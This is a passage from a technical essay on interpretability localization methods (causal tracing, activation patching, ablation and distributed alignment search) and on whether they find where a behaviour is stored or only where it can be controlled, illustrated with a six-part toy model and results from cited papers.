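# Localization methods in interpretability: do they find where a behaviour lives, or only where it is easiest to break?

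## What it means for a behaviour to be located in a model

Researchers use localization methods to find which parts of a neural network are responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle, refusing a harmful request, or ending a sentence with the right name. The method scores each part of the network, and researchers then say the behaviour is located in the highest-scoring parts. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that aims to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

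Knowing where a behaviour is located would be useful. If a fact is stored in a few known weights, an engineer might rewrite it and leave every other fact alone, which is the aim of knowledge editing. If a dangerous capability depends on a few components, an engineer might monitor them or switch them off. But a part can score highly under a localization method for several reasons. It may store the relevant information, or it may pass along information from elsewhere on its way to the output. Or disturbing it in any way may change the output, whatever its normal role.

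### Layers, heads, MLPs and interventions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

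Heads and MLPs add to the vector and never replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as follows, leaving aside a normalisation step:

vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine what a single head added to it. But every later layer also reads the sum, so a head in layer 3 can affect the answer indirectly, by changing what those layers compute.

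Much of the argument over localization depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for each prompt. A component, in the broad sense needed for this literature, is any part of the model a researcher can single out: a layer, a head, an MLP, a neuron, a weight, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of activation values.

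An intervention is an experiment on one run of the model. The researcher overwrites an activation with some other value and lets the rest of the computation carry on from there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, another survey, define the causal effect of a component o on an output F, such as the probability of the right answer, as

ΔF = F(with o set to a new value) − F(with o left alone)

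The formula doesn't specify the new value, which can be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Using the value from another prompt is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain its appeal with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on that prompt reflect many things, including that the text is English, that the subject is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing a component disturbs all of them. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only what depends on the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence isolates what depends on the language.

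Most experiments therefore use a pair of runs. The clean run has a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run has an altered prompt that does not.

### Storage, passage and control

Saying that a behaviour "lives" in part of a model can mean three different things. It can mean that the weights there store the information, so the model would know something else if those weights were different. It can mean that the information passes through a particular internal state when the model processes a given prompt. Or it can mean that changing that part changes the behaviour.

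Overwriting an activation gives direct evidence about control, and often about passage. It gives evidence about storage only with further argument, because an activation lasts for only one run and its content has to come from somewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction in its method. Activation patching shows where information "becomes causally effective during inference", for instance at routing modules or at bottlenecks where several signals combine. To find the source of a capability, the paper instead intervenes on the parameters, comparing a specialised model with the base model.

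An intervention can also control a behaviour without acting on the mechanism that normally produces it. Suppose a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream and the model starts refusing requests. The experiment shows that adding the vector can cause refusal, but not whether the model uses that direction when it refuses without the intervention.

Three terms distinguish these cases, and none of them implies that a component stores the behaviour. A component is *necessary* if removing it in a stated way makes the behaviour fail. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour appears when only that component carries the clean signal and everything else is held at a stated setting. It is a *convenient intervention point* if a researcher can change the behaviour through it, whether or not the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour.

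### A model with six parts

A toy model lets us check the terms against a known answer. A signal s is 1 on the clean prompt, say "The Space Needle is in", and 0 on a corrupted prompt about another landmark. An output of 1 means the model answers "Seattle".

| Part | Rule | Value on clean prompt | Value on corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 1 | 0 |
| B | s | 1 | 0 |
| R | min(1, A + B) | 1 | 0 |
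| N | 1 on every prompt | 1 | 1 |
| D | s, but nothing reads it | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Output | R × N + E | 1 | 0 |

By stipulation, A and B each store the fact in their own copy of the weights that connect the Space Needle with Seattle. R passes on whatever it receives from them. N is machinery that every prompt needs, D is a copy of the signal that no other part uses, and E is an unused direct connection to the output.

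Setting R alone to 0 on the clean prompt reduces the output to 0 × 1 + 0 = 0. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the share of performance that remains after the removal, which here is 1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. Setting R to 1, its clean value, on the corrupted prompt raises the output to 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, which recovers the whole gap between the corrupted and clean answers. R is also a good place to edit, because permanently holding it at 0 stops the model from outputting "Seattle", and holding it at 1 makes the model output "Seattle" for every landmark.

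R is thus necessary, sufficient and convenient, but it stores nothing. If A and B stored a different fact, R would relay that one by the same rule. An investigator who took meeting all three criteria as proof of storage would wrongly conclude that R's weights contain the fact about the Space Needle.

### The same part under other interventions

Even R's perfect score depends on which replacement value the investigator uses. If the investigator sets R to its average over an equal mix of clean and corrupted prompts, instead of to 0, then R and the output are both 0.5, and R looks half necessary. If the replacement comes from a second prompt about the Space Needle, on which s is also 1, then R keeps the value it already had, the output does not change, and R looks irrelevant.

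Sufficiency depends at least as much on how the other parts are set. The restoration above worked because every other part kept its corrupted value, and N is 1 on corrupted prompts too. If every other part is set to zero instead, N is 0 and the output is 1 × 0 + 0 = 0, so R no longer suffices. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. They put reference activations into everything *outside* the set and let the set compute its own values. With R as the whole set and the corrupted run as the reference, A and B are 0, so R computes min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 and the answer does not appear. Papers use "sufficient" for both kinds of result, although restoring R tests whether its clean value is enough to produce the answer downstream, while isolating R also tests whether it can reach that value on its own, which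 here it cannot.

In real models, the choice of intervention measurably affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared different ways of corrupting the prompt and different output metrics in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretations.

Patching results also depend on the choice of prompts. Patching finds components that process the difference between two prompts and misses those that treat both alike. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss any component that detects a question about political leaders, or that makes the answer a country, because both prompts use it equally. A different pair would reveal those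 components, so a component that seems uninvolved may be essential to something the two prompts have in common. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalising a patching result to prompts outside the distribution that produced it.

### Why restoring and removing can disagree

Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run and removing a clean value from a clean run can give different lists of parts, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small arrangements. Suppose X and Y feed Z, and only Z feeds the output.

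In an AND arrangement, Z is on only if both X and Y are on. Restoring X or Y alone in the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still off, while restoring Z brings the answer back. Removal is more informative here because switching off any one of the three in the clean run makes the answer disappear. It therefore identifies all three parts, whereas restoration identifies only Z.

An OR arrangement, in which Z is on if either input is on, reverses this. Restoring either X or Y alone is enough, but switching off X in the clean run does nothing, because Y keeps Z on. Restoration now identifies all three parts, while removal identifies only Z. A researcher who ran only the removal test would report that neither X nor Y matters, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. In the six-part model, R behaves as an OR over A and B, and the multiplication R × N behaves as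 an AND.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted run uses random words instead, removal identifies the word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Restoration identifies only the neuron, because the neuron needs both "Peace" and the head's output, and restoring either one alone is not enough. But the neuron's clean value already contains the result of all the clean computation before it, so a late component that only relays earlier results can look like a complete explanation when it is restored.

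Trained models contain OR arrangements too. In the circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", researchers found backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally supply the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice, but it understates how much the disabled head contributed. They conclude that restoring activations tests whether they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, that removing them tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, and that neither result implies the other.

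### The four methods and how surveys rank them

Causal tracing copies an internal state from a clean run into a corrupted run and measures how far this restores the original answer. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, noise, or its value on another prompt, and measures what the model loses. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out on each component. It scores components by the derivative of the output with respect to their activations, usually multiplied by a change in activation. Contrastive selection picks the components whose activity differs most between examples with and without the behaviour.

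Zhang and colleagues grade six families of localization methods by how strong a causal claim each supports. They class both causal tracing and ablation as causal attribution. They have no category for contrastive selection, but they include a clear example of it under magnitude analysis, where neurons are selected for being more active on text in one style than on text in another.

| Method | Family in Zhang and colleagues | Causal strength | Cost | Limitation they list |
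|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, ablation | Causal attribution | Strong | High | Intervention may introduce artifacts |
| Gradient attribution | Gradient detection | Moderate | Medium | Local proxy; may fail sanity checks |
| Contrastive selection | Magnitude analysis | Correlational | Low | Salience may not reflect causal necessity |

Of the remaining families, they rate circuit discovery as strong. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property off the activations, and they rate it as weak because the model may not use that property. They classify projecting internal states onto the output vocabulary as correlational. They advise screening with the less resource-intensive methods and confirming with the more intensive ones.

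Barez and colleagues place methods along a spectrum from correlational to causal rather than giving each a single grade. Testing a model's outputs shows what the model does, attribution and probing indicate where relevant information is, and interventions show how the computation produces the behaviour. Among methods for finding circuits, they say that activation patching gives "direct causal evidence" and that gradient approximations can miss nonlinear effects and interactions. The two surveys therefore agree on the order, at least for interventions and gradients. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes a sharper distinction. It holds that, of patching, gradient attribution and probing, only patching tests whether a component is necessary or sufficient, and it describes gradient scores as correlational estimates.

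The ranking is sound, but only as a measure of how directly each method tests control. The relay R would rank first under both of the "strong" methods in the table. Barez and colleagues also warn that a mechanism that passes causal tests may still not give reliable control over the behaviour. In the July 2026 conference version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues concede that the field has no unified benchmark for localization methods, which makes it hard to say whether the components a method identifies are the best ones.

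### What a causal claim should state

In the February 2026 position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to state three things when they make a claim: the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the intervention class (the manipulations that would measure it), and the equivalence class (the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart).

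Judea Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions into three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next one up. Refusal illustrates this. On the lowest rung, a researcher finds that some activations predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but does not show that the layer computes it. On the second rung, the researcher sets the activations to chosen values and the rate of refusal changes. Intervening there therefore changes refusal under the tested conditions, though this may not be *the* refusal mechanism. The top rung concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

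Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung, a stricter view than that of Heimersheim and Nanda, for whom a removal experiment tests necessity. On their account, patching that shifts the average output over a set of prompts establishes only a sufficient handle. A component is necessary if the output on a particular prompt would have been different without it, and showing this requires a model of what stays fixed during the removal. This is easier in a network than in medicine because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the component. However, the second run does not settle which replacement value counts as "without", and the results for R show how much that choice matters. As a practical step, Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do. They treat uniqueness as a further requirement, so researchers must rule out other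 pathways that would do the same job before they write "the circuit".

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Commonly, a paper reported a patching result with a verb like "encodes". The figure depends on treating such verbs as causal claims, which researchers who use them may not intend, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited 10 papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal conclusion follows, and found none. A second audit, of 30 papers by two human coders, also found none. As causal support, the papers often gave a score on a validation metric, such as the effect of an ablation or the faithfulness of a circuit, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the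 full model's output.

The approach of Joshi and colleagues supports only a modest claim about R: on prompts that differ only in s, setting R to its corrupted value while A, B and N keep their clean values lowers the output from 1 to 0. In a second model, R could compute s directly from the prompt and ignore A and B, so that R stores the fact. Every intervention on R alone gives the same output in both models, which puts them in the same equivalence class for these experiments. Such experiments therefore can't show whether R relays the fact or stores it. That requires intervening on A and B or looking at the weights.

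## Causal tracing and what restoring an internal state shows

Causal tracing repeats one restoring experiment at every token position and layer of a model to map where a clean internal state brings back the right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers do this while the model processes the subject's name, and several later methods for editing facts start from that conclusion.

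### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in", "Seattle". The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. Tracing a fact takes three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token after every layer.
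2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The other words arrive intact, so the prompt still asks for a city but no longer identifies the landmark.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the state with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute from this mixture of clean and corrupted states.

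The researcher repeats the restored run for each token and layer, and repeats the whole procedure with ten different samples of noise.

### From probabilities to a score

The score for a state is the probability it wins back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write it as

tracing effect = p(answer | noised subject, state restored) − p(answer | noised subject)

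They also use a fractional form, which divides this by everything the noise took away:

fractional effect = tracing effect / [p(answer | clean subject) − p(answer | noised subject)]

A fractional effect of 0 means restoring the state did not change the probability, and 1 means it brought back the full original probability. In the paper's example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. Suppose restoring some state raises the noised probability to 0.462. The tracing effect is then 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461, and the fractional effect is 0.461 / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

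The fractional form puts facts on a common scale, but it can make small effects look large. If noise lowers a probability only from 0.10 to 0.08, a gain of 0.01 also scores 0.5, whereas the same gain on the Space Needle prompt would score about 0.01. Several states along the same route can each score 0.5 or more, so the scores on a map need not add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a state holds half the fact.

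### Middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered much of the lost probability in two regions. The first was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from there. The second, a new finding, was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, a little under half of the total.

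"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention outputs to their corrupted values produced no such pattern. They therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to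 the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

All of this describes an average over prompts, and single facts often depart from it. The best fixed location for a ten-layer MLP window raised the average probability to 15.0%. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window separately for each prompt, the average was 23.6%. Some of that gap comes from picking the highest of many noisy numbers, but individual traces do differ. For "Windows Media Player", whose maker is Microsoft, the decisive token was "Windows" and not the last word of the name. The Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric didn't depend on "Electric". When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many of the peaks fell at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 that the standard editing methods change.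 (They also found almost no correlation between a fact's trace and the success of editing it.)

### A store and a relay get the same score

In the six-part model, the corrupted run has s = 0, so A, B, R, D and E are all 0 and N is 1. Restoring each part in turn gives:

| Part restored to its clean value | Output (R × N + E) | Fractional effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | min(1, 1 + 0) × 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
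| B | min(1, 0 + 1) × 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

Causal tracing correctly gives D and E a score of 0. It misses N because N has the same value in both runs. It also gives R, which only passes the fact on, the same score as A and B, which store it.

Blocking one part while restoring another can show the order in which they act. If we hold R at 0 while restoring A, the output stays at 0, so A must act through R. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a related technique, path patching, in which a change to one component reaches only one chosen target. This can show whether a component affects the output through a second component, or affects it directly while the second only adjusts the strength of the signal.

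Knowing the order in which components act still doesn't show which of them stores the information. Blocking R removes the effect of A even though R stores nothing, just as blocking the MLPs removed the effect of the lowest layers in GPT-2 XL. The blocking experiment shows that the signal needs the MLPs after it leaves the lowest layers. The MLPs may add stored information, or they may convert information already in the signal into a form that later layers can read. Meng and colleagues recognised that tracing concerns activations, and edited weights to test their claim about storage.

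The scores also depend on the corrupted background. A, B and R score 1 only because N still works, and noise strong enough to push N to 0 would bring all three scores down to 0. Restoration therefore shows that a clean state is enough to bring back the answer when combined with whatever the corruption left working.

### Noise against swapped words

The choice of corruption therefore matters. A researcher can swap the subject for a similar one, as in the earlier prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, instead of adding noise, so that the model still processes an ordinary sentence.

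*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, using both noise and swapped subjects. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. With swapped subjects that peak was barely visible, and across different window sizes the peak under noise was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

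One explanation is that noise damages parts of the model the researcher meant to leave intact. The paper found tentative evidence for this in the name-completion circuit, which handles sentences about John and Mary. On clean prompts, the heads that supply the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right one. Swapping the repeated name for the other one kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. After noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the model's full preference for the right name under swapping (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 under noise. This is the case of a damaged N, because the restored signal was clean but the parts that had to use it were not in their usual state.

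Noise can also be too weak. Meng and colleagues found that noise of only one standard deviation hardly disturbed the answer, which left almost nothing to restore. They got similar traces from several other forms of noise, including one matched to the observed distribution of embeddings, and took this as a sign of robustness. But these variants were all noise, so comparing them could not reveal the difference that swapping makes.

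### Windows and units of measurement

Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the two using Meng and colleagues' noise and probability measure, and found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. This can happen when a component responds only if both of its inputs are restored. Restoring a window can also keep out corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between the restored layers. A peak labelled "layer 17" for a ten-layer window therefore reflects the effect of restoring all ten layers together, and the paper advises restoring single layers first.

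The unit of measurement matters too, even for the finding about the last subject token. An alternative to probability is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a particular wrong one. The paper added up MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle tokens of the subject's name:

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
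|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token contributes the most when effects are measured in probability, but less than the middle tokens when they are measured in logit difference under noise. Probability also cannot fall below zero. If corruption has reduced the probability of the right answer to 3%, restoring a component that works against that answer can lower it by at most three percentage points, so the component may go unnoticed. In the name-completion circuit, measuring probability missed one of two such heads that logit difference detected. The paper recommends using logit difference and corrupting the prompt by swapping words where the task allows. With those settings, the case for a sharply localized site of recall is much weaker than the original maps suggest.

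### Other wordings and other models

If tracing found where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not change the result much. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a tool for exploring such methods, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL with a few facts.

| Prompt | Layer identified |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
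| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

This evidence comes from six hand-picked prompts about two facts. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no figures, and they say the variation needs a proper study. They also note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. A spread of eight layers is narrower than the ten-layer windows used for the original MLP result, so these cases hardly count against a broad claim about the middle of the network, but they are a problem for anyone who uses a trace to choose a single layer to edit.

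The region that causal tracing identifies may differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 17 models, using 100 facts that the model could complete. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of large effects from early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the largest effects came from attention in the earliest layers.

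Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention, but their results are mixed. When they blocked those attention layers during restoration, the effect hardly fell. They attribute this to weak blocking, and a stronger intervention that zeroed five layers at a time again pointed to early attention. Another possible explanation for the small drop is that the signal has a second route, as it does through A and B. Early attention at the last subject token also gathers the earlier pieces of a name such as "Space Needle" into one position, so restoration scores would be high there whether or not the attention weights contained anything about Seattle.

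### Patching a direction can open an unused path

So far the restored objects have been whole states or whole outputs. Researchers often want something finer, namely the direction in activation space that carries one piece of information. They can patch along a direction v of length 1 by changing an activation h into

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the activation from the other prompt. This moves h along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

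Mixing parts of two natural states can produce a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which lies about 1.41 from the centre. They found that several common methods produce such unnatural states. Many are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that normal prompts don't, and the model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

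Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way this can happen, and D and E in the six-part model reproduce it. D and E can be treated as the two coordinates of one activation, which is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one. Restoring the whole activation doesn't change the output, because no other part reads D, and E is 0 on both prompts. Patching only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, instead gives (½, ½), because the clean activation projects onto v with length 1/√2 and the corrupted one with length 0. E is now ½, so the output is 0 × 1 + ½ = ½, and the patch has restored half of the answer through a connection that the model never uses.

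The diagonal combines two unrelated directions. Activity along D differs between the prompts but is disconnected from the output, while activity along E can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it does not vary between prompts. Makelov and colleagues argue that MLPs are likely to contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps an MLP's 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output, and activity along some of them will differ between any two prompts.

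They tested this on the name-completion task using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. They wanted a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the circuit, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% means the preference reversed.

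| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model give the right name. The result was similar for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching learned directions changed the answer but patching whole MLP activations did not.

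Original causal tracing is less exposed to this problem because it restores complete states, so it cannot separate D from E within a state. The risk arises when a researcher searches for the direction that works best.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object mainly that the test for an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusions. They use Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. Yet the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output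 unchanged. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5. After removing the disconnected part, Wu and colleagues get 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

That figure depends on patching with a vector that they shortened by removing its disconnected part. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, the result is 5 again and the good direction passes. But the deceptive direction, the diagonal between the first two units, also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling, so their broader point still holds in this network. The table for the name-completion task doesn't have this weakness, because there the test and the whole-activation patch both distinguish the MLP from the residual stream.

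Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% but changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components and that three contributions of that size would change the choice. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and may have learned only to output one particular answer. Wu and colleagues would require training on many examples and testing on new ones.

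The underlying disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues argue that natural activity has components the next layer ignores, as a matter of geometry, and that a direction that includes them still reveals real causal structure. The diagonal through D and E does reveal what *could* change the output, but not how the model produces "Seattle" on ordinary prompts, since E is 0 on all of them.

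In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens in practice. They added artificial pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows whether a successful patch relied on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS was trained on a model whose added pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81–100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from those pathways. Measuring how far the patched states were from natural ones did not expose these false successes, which on this task tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

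The evidence from the unmodified models is more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that carries the information, about 30% of its successes at the final token on a verb-agreement task relied on such neurons. Their check is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures for the other models do not rule out pathways that use such combinations.

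## Ablation and what removing a component shows

Ablation is the reverse of causal tracing. The researcher removes a component's contribution from a clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. This is meant to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, but the result can be misleading. If a component contributes to the behaviour, removing it may have no effect because other components compensate. The behaviour may also disappear when the researcher removes a component with no special connection to it, because the whole model depends on that component.

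### What to put in a component's place

Later layers still take input from an ablated component, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output. The simplest is zero. Suppose one number in a head's output varies between 4 and 6 from prompt to prompt. The variation carries the information, but zeroing also removes the constant 5 around which the number varies. Later layers may depend on that constant, and zero is a value that no prompt produces.

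Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Zeroing heads' outputs gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar prompts that mention three different names. This kept the information that a head was supplying a name but removed which name it was. They didn't average over the original prompts because one name always appears twice in those, so the average would have preserved information about the repetition, which the model needs to find the answer.

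Two other options are to add random noise to the component's value and to substitute its value on another prompt, which is resample ablation.

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves or adds | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output, including its constant part | Nothing of the original | Often large |
| Noise | More of the original signal as the noise grows | A blurred original plus random content | Often large |
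| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Whatever those prompts share | Smaller, though perhaps no prompt produces the average |
| Resample | Whatever differs between the two prompts | What they share, plus content from the other prompt | Small for the component itself, but it may clash with the rest |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer averaging and resampling because these keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both methods can still disturb the model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. The final residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head, 99% when they averaged it, and 100% when they zeroed it.

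The methods also remove different amounts of signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on a single scale. For two prompts with opposite answers, 1 is the component's clean value, −1 is its value on the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the component favours neither answer. Zeroing and averaging land at different points on this scale for different prompts, so two ablation scores may not reflect the same amount of removal. In the six-part model, R's neutral value is 0.5, so zeroing R moves it to −1 on this scale, which replaces the signal for the Space Needle with the signal for some other landmark.

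### Removing the six parts

The table shows how much each removal lowers the output on the clean prompt, where the intact model outputs 1. The averages are over an equal mix of clean and corrupted prompts, and the resampled values come from the corrupted prompt.

| Removed | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
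| N | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who zeroes one component at a time will identify R and N but miss A and B, which store the fact but score the same as the unused D. Resampling correctly shows that N does not help tell landmarks apart, but it still misses A and B.

Replacing A and B with their averages doesn't change the answer on the clean prompt, even when the investigator replaces both. Each becomes 0.5, so R still computes min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The damage appears only on the corrupted prompt, where the result rises from 0 to 1 and the model outputs "Seattle" for the wrong landmark. Adding noise can make even E look important, although E contributes nothing on any prompt. Adding 1 to E raises the output to 2, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.

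### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model's performance. Replacement deletes the information that the component carried about the prompt, and only this effect reflects what the component contributes. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. This can make the model treat one prompt as another, or put it in a state that did not occur in training.

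Their remedy is to replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

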